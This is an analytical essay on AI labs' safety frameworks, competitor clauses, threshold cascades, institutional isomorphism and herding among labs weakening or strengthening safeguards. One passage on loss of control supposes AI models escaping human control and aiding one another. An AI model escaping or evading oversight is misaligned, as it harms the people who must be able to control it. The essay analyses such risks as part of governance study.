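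Anthropic reasoned in its 2024 clause that if another developer had an unprotected model, the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would be small. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

In 2026, Anthropic added the argument that if careful labs paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues had noted a few months earlier that no framework openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for these clauses. Anthropic has now come close to giving that reason, although it describes the loss as one to society and not to its business.

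Both arguments have some force. A safeguard protects less if attackers can avoid it without extra effort, and a lab that falls far behind has less influence over how others build AI. But the argument from marginal risk works only if Lab A's model is a complete substitute for Lab B's.

### When a second weak model adds risk

Williams and colleagues write in their brief that lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

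Even a partial failure of these conditions can matter a great deal. In the example, suppose half of the terrorist groups don't know about Lab A's model, or can't easily use it, and turn to Lab B's instead. This is most likely when Lab B is the better-known company. The average chance of success is then 5.5%. If Lab B removes its safeguards because Lab A has none, the average rises to 10%. If the two models have different strengths, a group that can use both without safeguards might do better than 10%.

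The number of users matters more for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a user's delusions harms people who were not looking for a harmful model and would never have switched to a worse one. If a second company relaxes its safeguards against these failures, it exposes its own users too, and the total harm grows with their number.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. If two labs each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one lab. With five such labs it is about 4.9%. Several escaped models might also help one another, so the real figure could be higher.

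The case for a competitor clause is stronger when anyone can download the less protected model. The developer can't recall the copies, so the model stays available for good. A thief also has little reason to steal a protected model if an equally capable one is free. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to compare their model with freely available ones when they decide how well to guard it against theft. It is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards.

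A competitor that keeps control of its model can still repair its safeguards, but looking at one decision at a time tends to miss that the value of the repair depends on other labs' safeguards. If Lab A repairs its model while Lab B's safeguards are in place, the terrorist group's chance falls from 10% to 1%. If Lab B has removed its safeguards, Lab A's repair achieves nothing, because the group can use Lab B's model. When neither lab has safeguards, each can truthfully claim that acting alone would not help, although together they could remove most of the risk.

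Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a hypothetical case in which a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable. A lab that recognised a danger and later weakened its safeguards would also find it hard to call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

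### What a lab would have to verify

To rely on marginal risk, a lab has to show that the other model has crossed a capability threshold and has weaker safeguards, and that lowering the lab's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how a lab would do any of this.

Labs struggle to establish the first point even about their own models, as the ambiguous biological tests of 2025 showed. It was even harder to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both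 organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A competitor without those figures would have had much less evidence.

Safeguards are harder still to compare from outside. A company may keep some of them secret because publishing them would help attackers or rivals. Two companies can also protect their models equally well with different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard doesn't prove a model is unprotected. Labs have occasionally tested one another's models, which makes comparison easier, but tests of a model's behaviour may not reveal every protection.

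To make the final judgement, a lab must decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk and then predict what attackers and users will do. Commercial pressure can bias this judgement towards weaker safeguards, since the lab saves money if it concludes that a rival's model is very capable and badly protected.

OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is a protection. If OpenAI applied this requirement strictly, it could seldom use the clause, at least in response to a rival that kept its safeguards secret. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no comparable standard of proof.

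Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios in Appendix A applies. Until 2026, its policy had a demanding starting point, and this uncertainty was a reason to keep strong safeguards. The new policy has a weaker starting point, which stays in place when the evidence is unclear.

### How one lab's retreat can spread

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how one person's action can set off everyone else's, or fail to, because of a small difference between people. In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. The main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to labs that weaken their safeguards. (These thresholds have nothing to do with the capability thresholds in safety frameworks.)

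Suppose each of five labs weakens its safeguards once a certain number of the others have, and this threshold is 0 for Lab A, 1 for Lab B, 2 for Lab C, 3 for Lab D and 4 for Lab E. Lab A weakens its safeguards first, which is enough for Lab B to follow. Two labs have now weakened theirs, so Lab C follows, then Lab D, then Lab E. All five end up with weaker safeguards, even though Lab E would have kept its own if only three others had weakened theirs.

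If Lab B's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only Lab A would weaken its safeguards. Labs B and C would each be waiting for a second lab to do so, and Labs D and E would be waiting for more. The average threshold would rise only from 2 to 2.2, but the number of labs that weaken their safeguards would drop from five to one. An observer who saw only the results might describe the first industry as reckless and the second as responsible with one exception, even though four of the five labs have the same threshold in both.

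A rapid fall is easier under the actual clauses than in this example. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's both apply as soon as one other developer has a sufficiently dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so each lab has a threshold of 1 on paper. If one lab has a threshold of 0 and the other four have thresholds of 1, all four can follow at once. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. A capable newcomer with no safety framework would be enough to start it.

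Without that first developer, five labs with thresholds of 1 would all keep their safeguards indefinitely, and their clauses would look harmless. So a few years of intact safeguards is weak evidence that they would survive one serious defection.

A lab's real threshold may also be higher than the one on paper, because these clauses allow it to weaken its safeguards but don't require it to. It might hold back to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits or because its staff object. OpenAI would also have to defend the change in public. Outsiders can't learn the real thresholds from the policies, and in Granovetter's model, a small error about one of them can completely change the prediction.

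One lab's mistake about a rival can also lead other labs to weaken their safeguards. In the five-lab example, after Lab B's threshold has risen to 2, only Lab A has weakened. If Lab B wrongly believes that Lab C has weakened too, it will count two labs and follow them. Two labs will then actually have weak safeguards, so Lab C will follow, and then Labs D and E. Lab B's false belief will have led four more labs to weaken their safeguards, so the difficulty of verification matters even to labs that made no mistake themselves.

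### Staying ahead of the weakest lab

OpenAI tried to prevent a race to weaken safeguards by promising to keep its own more protective than those of the developer whose behaviour triggered the clause. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such minimum.

To see what the promise allows, suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI and a rival both start at 80. The rival cuts its safeguards to 60, and OpenAI lowers its own to 65. The rival then cuts to 40 and OpenAI to 45, then the rival to 20 and OpenAI to 25. OpenAI has been more protective than the rival after every cut, but it has given up 55 of its 80 points.

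The promise would slow the decline but not stop it. OpenAI could not be the first to lower its safeguards, and it would have to confirm and announce each step. But the promise only requires OpenAI to stay more protective than another company, and it sets no minimum level of protection.

OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, could stop the decline if the company always measured from the original level of risk, but the clause doesn't specify a baseline. If OpenAI measured from the current level each time, small increases could add up. Twenty decisions that each raised total risk by 2% would together raise it by about 49%. These decisions could come from several companies, and Williams and colleagues warn that nobody may notice the total if each lab looks only at its own contribution.

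### Clauses that pull upwards

A clause can also lead a lab to strengthen its safeguards when another lab does. If the five labs in Granovetter's model had thresholds for strengthening safeguards, one lab's improvement could spread to all of them, just as a retreat did.

Anthropic's Appendix A makes a promise of this kind about "highly capable" models, those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and must delay development and release until it can.

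The word "every" limits what this promise can do. In a group of five labs at the same level, Anthropic would have a threshold of 4, meaning the promise would bind it only once the other four had acted. It could therefore complete a general improvement but not start one, and a single careless competitor would release it from the obligation. If two labs each made only this promise, both could keep it by waiting for the other.

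Two other promises in the appendix don't require everyone else to act first. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must make its own strong argument for safety and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If even one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily delay anything. GovAI welcomed the second promise as support for a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to copy it.

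These promises still leave a gap if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and its competitors wouldn't all be safe, so the appendix wouldn't require it to delay, even though a delay might be most valuable in that situation. Anthropic could still choose to pause.

The appendix may soon matter in practice. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. A delay under Appendix A would also depend on how close Anthropic's competitors were and how well they had protected their models, so the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported later that month doesn't show that Anthropic was acting under the appendix.

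Labs will find it hard to get evidence about their competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). It warned that companies can easily hide training runs and have a strong incentive to cheat. If so, a promise that depends on strong evidence about all competitors will rarely take effect unless those competitors let outsiders inspect their work.

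Labs can also lead one another to strengthen their safeguards without such a clause. Amodei says he asked people who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. This is a rival's account of other companies' motives, but the mechanism is plausible. It also needs less verification than a clause does, since a lab can respond to losing a recruit without measuring anyone's safeguards.

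A shared standard would reduce the need to compare labs. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on AI development and a requirement that every developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A competitor that failed to meet the standard would be breaking the rules, and its failure would not lower the requirement for everyone else. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit would be or what evidence a lab would need to pass it.

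## Why organisations in the same field become alike

Labs' policies can also become alike without any clause that ties them together. By late 2025, most published frameworks included conditions for halting a release, although no competitor clause required them. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations doing the same kind of work become similar because they adapt to what others expect a proper organisation to look like, as well as to the practical demands of the work. These changes don't necessarily make them better at what they do. DiMaggio and Powell called this process institutional isomorphism.

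Organisations become alike within an organisational field, which is wider than an industry because it includes the main suppliers, customers and regulators as well as the companies that make similar products. The field of advanced AI would include the labs, chip makers such as NVIDIA, the government departments that buy models, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. DiMaggio and Powell thought that new fields usually contain a lot of variety, but that their members become more alike as they deal with one another more often and come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. Sixteen companies signing the same commitments in Seoul fits this description.

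### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

DiMaggio and Powell identified three pressures towards similarity. Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on, and from the expectations of society. A government can require a practice by law, and a large customer can make it a condition of a contract. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be strongest when an organisation gets its money or other essential resources from a single source that it can't easily replace. They expected a field to become more uniform when all its members rely on the same source or have many dealings with the state. The US Defense Department applied coercive pressure when it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude.

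Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. An organisation that doesn't know what works may copy one that seems successful, because copying takes less effort than finding its own answer and is easier to defend if things go wrong. Some copying is unintentional, because employees take familiar practices with them when they change jobs. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to imitate others more when their goals are vague or they poorly understand how their methods produce results, and to become alike faster when there are few models to copy. In the autumn of 2023, Anthropic's safety framework was the only published example for a lab that wanted to write its own.

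Later researchers distinguished several reasons an organisation may copy a practice: large or successful organisations use it, it seems to have worked for others, or many others have adopted it. Following the majority can be reasonable when others' choices are evidence that a practice is worthwhile, as in what economists call an information cascade.

Controversial practices may spread differently. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, describes a 2008 study by Briscoe and Safford. The study found that other organisations took up a contested practice after a staunch opponent adopted it, but that adoption by a leading organisation did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, GovAI had good reason to worry when Anthropic, the lab best known for promising to pause, dropped the promise.

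Normative pressure comes from the professions. People with the same training tend to agree about what counts as competent or responsible work, and they take those standards to whichever organisation employs them. They also keep in touch through conferences, professional associations and former colleagues. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be strongest where employers rely heavily on academic credentials and where managers are active in professional associations. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 is an example of a professional network acting across organisations, since staff at competing labs publicly supported the same view of what AI development might require.

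These pressures often work together. Suppose a lab hires a safety researcher from a rival. The researcher recommends the rival's testing policy while a legislature is considering making such policies compulsory. The lab might adopt the policy because of the researcher's professional standards, the rival's reputation or the expected law, and even its managers might not know which mattered most.

### How this differs from market competition

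Competition makes companies alike too. If one lab finds a way to train models at half the cost, its rivals have to adopt something similar or lose business. In *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, Heugens and Lander (2007) explain that practices spread under competitive pressure because they make organisations more efficient, and under institutional pressure because they make organisations more legitimate, meaning that others see them as acting properly.

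Competitive and institutional pressure can both lead a lab to weaken its safeguards. The pressure is competitive if the lab loosens a filter because customers are leaving for a less restrictive rival, and institutional if it does so because weaker filters have come to seem normal and nobody will criticise it any more. Winning back the customers might be enough to reverse the change in the first case, but the second might need a change in what regulators, staff and the public expect.

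It is hard to tell whether an organisation adopts a practice to look legitimate or to gain practical benefits, because legitimacy can be profitable. A lab that meets an expectation by publishing a safety framework may reassure a bank that is choosing an AI supplier, and so gain a customer. Publishing a framework late doesn't show that a lab did so only for appearances. Tolbert and Zucker argued in 1983 that early adopters of a practice want its practical benefits, while late adopters mainly want to look legitimate. But Kennedy and Fiss found in 2009 that early and late adopters had both motives, according to Boxenbaum and Jonsson.

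### Similar policies, different practice

The policy that outsiders expect may be expensive or badly suited to the work, or it may conflict with what other outsiders expect. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) described how organisations often respond by adopting the policy officially while their staff continue to work by other rules. They called this decoupling. One of their examples is a company that commissions economic forecasts that perhaps nobody there reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if the company's plans fail, managers can use them to show they were prudent.

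Organisations can decouple policy from practice because outsiders can easily see a policy but not the daily work, and usually assume that people are doing what the policy describes. Outside pressure therefore mostly affects the policy, while costs, deadlines and local habits shape the work. Organisations in the same industry end up with similar formal structures but may show "much diversity in actual practice", as Meyer and Rowan put it.

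Suppose two labs promise, in identical words, to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. One gives its testers six weeks and lets them delay the launch. The other gives them three days and has already announced the release date. Similar frameworks are therefore equally weak evidence that labs would make the same mistakes and that they all have the protections they describe.

Nobody in the second lab has to be lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations often act in good faith and work hard to make things turn out well, even when the official procedures don't help them. The testers with three days might do excellent work in that time.

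Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be more common where results are hard to judge. A customer can quickly tell whether a car works, but judging how well a school has educated its pupils is much harder, so people tend to rely on things like qualifications and official approval. AI labs produce both kinds of results. Customers soon notice whether a model writes good code, but years without a catastrophe don't show whether a lab's safeguards prevented one. By this reasoning, labs' safety policies should be easier to decouple from practice than their product quality policies.

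Researchers have found decoupling in many places. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Brunsson and Olsen's study of a radical reform at Sweden's state railway. Managers expected near chaos, but trains ran and supervisors worked almost as before. The reform had been easy to agree on because it changed so little for the departments that ran the railway.

According to the same review, organisations decouple more often when they face strong coercion, distrust whoever is applying the pressure, or doubt that the new practice works. Westphal and Zajac found that companies which adopted long-term pay plans for chief executives late, under institutional pressure, were less likely to put them into effect. Decoupling is less common where powerful people inside the organisation care about the practice, or where customers, suppliers and shareholders press for it. Employees sometimes refuse to go along with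 decoupling if it would take them too far from their professional role.

Close inspection makes decoupling harder to hide. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations would try to minimise inspection or turn it into a formality, and that outside bodies would often let them, because trust is easier for everyone. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access goes against this prediction. The White House accord leaves more room for inspection to become a formality, because it does not require that outside auditors have that kind of access.

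### How well the theory has done in tests

Despite the theory's influence, few researchers have checked its central claim that organisations in a field become more alike over time. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that most studies assume this and examine how a particular practice spreads. But organisations can adopt the same new practice and still become more varied in other ways.

Studies that measured similarity had mixed results. Kraatz and Zajac found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, partly because the colleges were competing for students. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that most of the public organisations they studied in the United Kingdom had changed in the direction of institutional pressure, but had converged much less on a common practice. AI labs could show the same pattern. Every signatory of the Seoul commitments could publish a framework,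 as promised, but the frameworks could set very different thresholds.

The best summary of the statistical evidence comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. In a 2007 working paper, Heugens and Lander pooled 234 correlations from 51 studies. A correlation is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

| Relationship | Effect sizes | Average correlation |
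|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and similarity | 56 | 0.07 |
| Mimetic pressure and similarity | 89 | 0.09 |
| Normative pressure and similarity | 39 | 0.10 |
| Similarity and the organisation's performance | 50 | 0.23 |

All three pressures had statistically significant but very small effects. Suppose half the organisations in a field face strong normative pressure, the other half face weak pressure, and half of all the organisations adopt some practice. A correlation of 0.10 between pressure and adoption would mean that 55% of those under strong pressure adopt it, compared with 45% of those under weak pressure. Other factors must explain most of the variation between organisations.

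The effects also varied between settings. For coercive and normative pressure, the range of likely true effects included zero, so in some settings these pressures may do nothing or even make organisations less alike. Mimetic pressure had a more consistent effect, which came mainly from organisations copying what many others had done. For normative pressure, shared credentials mattered somewhat more than professional networks.

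Heugens and Lander found weaker effects in private organisations than in public ones, and in the United States than elsewhere. Most labs with safety frameworks are American companies, so the average effects may be too high for them. Studies that followed organisations over time also found smaller effects than studies that compared them at a single moment. Heugens and Lander took this as a sign that organisations may grow alike in some periods and drift apart in others. Effects were larger in more recent studies, perhaps because results that contradicted an established theory had become harder to publish.

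The published version of the meta-analysis, Heugens and Lander's *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), concluded that social structure has a "weak" influence on organisations. It also found that conforming improved both an organisation's reputation and its more tangible results, whereas the working paper had found clear evidence only for reputation. If conforming does bring these benefits, organisations have a reason to conform even when nobody is forcing them.

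In the working paper, almost half the correlations between the three pressures and similarity concerned imitation. Mizruchi and Fein had argued in 1999 that researchers favoured imitation as an explanation without ruling out the other two pressures, partly because theories about power had gone out of fashion among North American social scientists. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that imitation may be easier to study with the statistical methods that many researchers prefer.

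If companies adopt a new accounting method one after another, and each is more likely to adopt it when many others already have, they may be imitating each other. They may also share a bank that is gradually making the method a condition of its loans, or hire accountants from universities that have begun to teach it. The number of earlier adopters would predict the next adoption in all three cases, so that pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. A series of similar announcements by AI labs could have the same explanations.

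### Whether organisations can resist

Critics have also objected that the theory portrays organisations as too passive, able only to comply with outside demands. Christine Oliver answered this in 1991 by listing five ways an organisation can respond to pressure. Labs have responded in most of these ways.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example from AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Complies | Amazon and Microsoft publish frameworks by the deadline agreed in Seoul |
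| Compromise | Meets part of the demand, or bargains over it | Anthropic allows some government intelligence work in 2024 but keeps its ban on weapons design |
| Avoidance | Hides its failure to comply, or escapes the demand | A hypothetical lab publishes a testing policy that its staff have no time to follow |
| Defiance | Openly refuses | Anthropic rejects the Defense Department's terms in 2026 |
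| Manipulation | Tries to change the demand itself | Amodei proposes what a law on the pace of AI development should contain |

Manipulation, in Oliver's sense, need not be dishonest, and the idea already appears in the early theory. Meyer and Rowan wrote that powerful organisations try to turn their own goals and procedures into rules for everyone. Their example was car makers, which try to influence both the legal standards for cars and the public's idea of a desirable car. Similarly, the laws that now require AI labs to have safety frameworks drew on frameworks that the labs had written themselves, so some of the coercive pressure on labs today began as a voluntary choice by a few of them.

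Oliver's account makes the theory more realistic but also harder to disprove. Supporters can say that the pressure worked if a lab conforms, and that the lab responded strategically if it refuses. A useful version would have to predict how a given lab will respond. The research on decoupling partly does this, because it links an organisation's response to things outsiders can sometimes observe, such as how much power its executives have over the board.

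*Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) argues that research in this tradition has concentrated on convergence and neglected how institutions grow apart. The pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described can produce differences too. Greve found that American radio stations imitated others within their own local markets, which created groups of similar stations but not a uniform industry. Professional norms can also slow change. Jonsson found that mutual fund firms with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower to offer index funds, which went against the analysts' professional norms. The same proposal to loosen a safeguard might fail at a lab where safety researchers have more influence but pass easily at one where they have less.

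### Research on AI companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of decoupling in technology companies' work on AI ethics. Employees whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development described a gap between their companies' policies, practices and outcomes. Product launches took priority, ethical goals were hard to express in the metrics used to reward staff, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Raising a concern could also put them at personal risk.

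This evidence supports Meyer and Rowan's account, but it concerns ethics work across technology companies and relies on the experience of people whose job was to push for change. A promise to test a model for biological or hacking abilities is more specific than a general ethical principle, so it may be easier to tell whether a company has kept it.

No published study appears to have tested institutional isomorphism on frontier labs' safety frameworks. A purely statistical test would have little chance of detecting it. With twelve frameworks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, but in the 2007 meta-analysis none of the three pressures had an average correlation with similarity above 0.10. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 reliably would take nearly 800 organisations. Evidence about why particular labs changed their policies, such as internal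 documents or interviews with decision-makers, would be more informative.

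## Why decision makers copy one another

Economists have studied deliberate copying, which they usually call herding. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), Bikhchandani and Sharma say that an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it when she learns that they decided against it. When every investor sells shares because interest rates rose, they are responding to a common cause rather than copying one another, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding". The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 may have been spurious herding.

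Real herding can happen because a lab thinks others know something it doesn't, because its managers fear being wrong alone, or because other labs' choices change which option is best for it. Each of these causes can lead to the same announcements, but they differ in which lab is likely to move first and what would undo the change.

### Following what others seem to know

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. The result is now usually called an information cascade.

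Suppose several labs decide in turn whether to drop an expensive safeguard. The safeguard is equally likely to be necessary or useless, and the answer is the same for every lab. Each lab runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and the labs' errors are independent. The labs can see earlier choices but not earlier test results. If a lab's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test. Banerjee used the same rule for ties because it minimizes herding.

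1. Lab A has only its own test to go on. Suppose the test suggests that the safeguard is useless, so Lab A drops it.
2. Lab B can work out Lab A's result from its choice. If Lab B's test agrees, it drops the safeguard too. If the test disagrees, the two results cancel out, so Lab B follows its own test and keeps the safeguard. Either way, its choice reveals its result.
3. Suppose Lab B also dropped the safeguard. Lab C now knows of two results in favour of dropping it. If Lab C's own test says the safeguard is necessary, either Labs A and B are right and Lab C is wrong (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147), or the reverse is true (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063). The chance that dropping the safeguard is right is therefore 0.147 ÷ 0.210, or 70%. Lab C drops it whatever its own test says.
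4. Lab D knows that Lab C would have dropped the safeguard anyway, so it learns nothing from Lab C's choice. It is in the same position as Lab C and makes the same decision, as does every lab after it.

If Labs A and B make different choices, their results cancel out. Lab C is then in the position Lab A was in, and the process starts again.

A herd starts if the first two labs' tests agree. Both tests are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. They disagree with probability 0.42, in which case the next two labs start afresh with the same odds. The chance that a herd settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. Herds also form quickly, with a 58% chance that one has started after two labs have chosen and an 82% chance after four.

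A lab that relied on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so a lab that joins a herd is right to do so. But herding makes the labs more likely to all be wrong at once. If five labs each followed their own tests, all five would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. If they decide in turn and watch one another, all five will be wrong 9% of the time, because the rest will be wrong whenever the first two are.

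Herding also wastes most of the evidence. If eleven labs shared their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time, and that figure would keep falling as more labs joined. A herd's error rate stays at 16% however many labs join, because the herd always follows a lead of two test results.

Banerjee gives an extreme example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. People initially think A is very slightly more likely to be better. Of 100 people, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A happens to choose first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else also chooses A, even though the group's combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

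Small changes to the rules can make the herd less reliable. In the model Bikhchandani and colleagues used to calculate the chance of a wrong cascade, a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. Lab C then can't be sure that Lab B's test agreed with Lab A's, but it still follows them, and the herd is wrong about 25% of the time.

A slightly better-informed leader can do even more damage. If Lab A's test were right 71% of the time and everyone knew it, Lab B would follow Lab A even when Lab B's own test disagreed. Every later lab would do the same, so the whole industry would rely on Lab A's test and be wrong 29% of the time. By this reasoning, it can be harmful for the lab with the best reputation for safety to announce first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of research, mentions an old remedy.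 According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges could not follow senior ones.

Banerjee suggests another remedy: stopping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If several labs finished their assessments before any of them announced a decision, later labs would have several independent opinions to learn from.

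### Why a little evidence can reverse a cascade

A cascade looks more convincing as it grows, but the evidence behind it doesn't improve. If fifty labs have dropped the safeguard, the fifty-first still knows of only two more test results for dropping it than against it.

Suppose an outside evaluator publishes a test that is also right 70% of the time, and its result indicates that the safeguard is necessary. This cancels one of the two earlier results. If the next lab's own test also indicates that the safeguard is necessary, the lab's evidence is evenly balanced, so it follows its own test and keeps the safeguard. The labs' choices are informative again, and whether the safeguard is necessary is an open question.

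If the herd was wrong, there is a 70% chance that the next lab's test will show this. The labs after it then start afresh and have an 84% chance of settling on the right answer, so the overall chance that the herd reverses is about 59%. If the herd was right and the evaluator was wrong, the chance of a reversal is less than 5%. One modest piece of public evidence is therefore far more likely to correct a wrong herd than to overturn a right one.

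With this rule for ties, the public evidence has to be at least as strong as one lab's private test. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that slightly weaker evidence can be enough when people toss a coin instead, because Lab B's choice may have been due to chance. They describe a village in New Mexico where the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949, the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers thought the corn tasted worse than the old variety, even though it yielded three times as much. This may have been a cascade that broke when new information arrived, although the farmers might have learned about the taste from their own harvests.

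Real herds may be harder to reverse than the model implies. Reversal depends on Lab D realising that Lab C was only following the others, but people often treat each follower as separate evidence, as if fifty labs were fifty test results. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, herds in models that include this mistake can grow more and more confident in the wrong answer. Overconfidence can have the opposite effect, because someone who trusts their own evidence too much is less likely to join a herd, which gives everyone after them more to learn from.

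The order of decisions is fixed in the basic model, but labs can choose when to act. The survey describes a model by Zhang in which some people have better information than others, and each person knows only the quality of their own. Everyone waits because they might learn from others. The best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting, so they act first, and everyone else follows immediately. An information cascade can therefore look like a long quiet period followed by a sudden rush, even if no new event explains the timing.

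The assumption that one lab's choice doesn't affect how well another's turns out fits the labs worst, because they compete for customers, staff and government contracts. Even a tiny reward for matching other labs would break Lab B's tie in favour of copying Lab A. Every later lab would then do the same, and the herd would be wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single lab. Herding would be weaker if labs gained by being different, for instance because some customers will pay for the safeguard when few labs offer it.

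In the model, labs also see what others decide but not why. Real labs publish reasons and some test results, and a safety framework contains many graded choices, which reveal more than a yes or no. When people can choose from a continuous range, a small difference in their evidence usually shows up in what they choose, so cascades don't normally form. But sharing some reasons may not be enough to prevent cascades. In one example from the survey, each person also sees the private evidence of the person just before them, and wrong cascades can still form and last forever.

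### Being wrong in company

In the cascade model, everyone is trying to find the right answer. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) considers managers who care about their reputation in the job market. Such a manager may copy another manager's investment and ignore good evidence against it, because being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong together. This can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

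The model has two managers who decide one after the other. Each is either able or not, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers receive useful information, while the others receive noise. Observers later judge each manager's ability from both decisions and the outcome. Able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, lecture, 2011). Two managers who make the same mistake may therefore both be able but unlucky. If they disagree, it is more likely that at least one isn't able.

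Suppose half of all managers are able. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that all able managers receive the same information, which is right 70% of the time, while the others' information is no better than separate coin tosses. Observers who assume that both managers acted on their own information will judge the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

| The second manager's decision | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
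|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 64% | 53% |
| Different from the first manager's | 47% | 20% |

In this example, a second manager whose information contradicts the first manager's decision does better by hiding it and agreeing. Two able managers would never have disagreed, so disagreeing is worse for the second manager's reputation than sharing a mistake, even if the second manager turns out to be right.

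Copying is the safer choice for the second manager even if observers realise that the manager is copying. They then learn nothing from the agreement and still think there is a 50% chance that the manager is able. If the manager instead makes a different choice, revealing contrary information, that estimate falls to 33% on average.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding doesn't require able managers to make the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did, but only because they assumed a precise starting belief about whether the investment was good. If the investment already looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, the first manager's decision to invest makes success look more likely still. A second manager who wants to appear able will then want to invest too, even with some private evidence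 against it, because that choice will probably turn out to be right.

A lab's chief executive might reason in the same way about a safeguard that a respected rival has just dropped. If the lab also drops it and an accident follows, the executive can say that the best people in the field made the same decision. If the lab keeps it and loses customers for no apparent benefit, the executive will look like the only one who misjudged the danger. The same pressure can also favour caution. Once most labs have paused some kind of training, an executive who continues and has an accident will take the blame alone.

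Reputational herding should be harder to reverse than a cascade. In the extreme example, a second manager who became privately certain that the first was wrong would still gain by agreeing. New evidence therefore helps less if each manager waits for someone else to act on it first. A reversal is more likely when the leading lab changes its mind or when observers begin to blame people for following it.

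The assumption that managers care only about looking able fits AI labs worst. Some lab leaders own large stakes in their companies, and all of them would suffer in a global catastrophe. Labs also have several audiences with different ideas of good judgement. A recruit who cares about safety may admire a lab for keeping a safeguard that an investor considers a waste of money.

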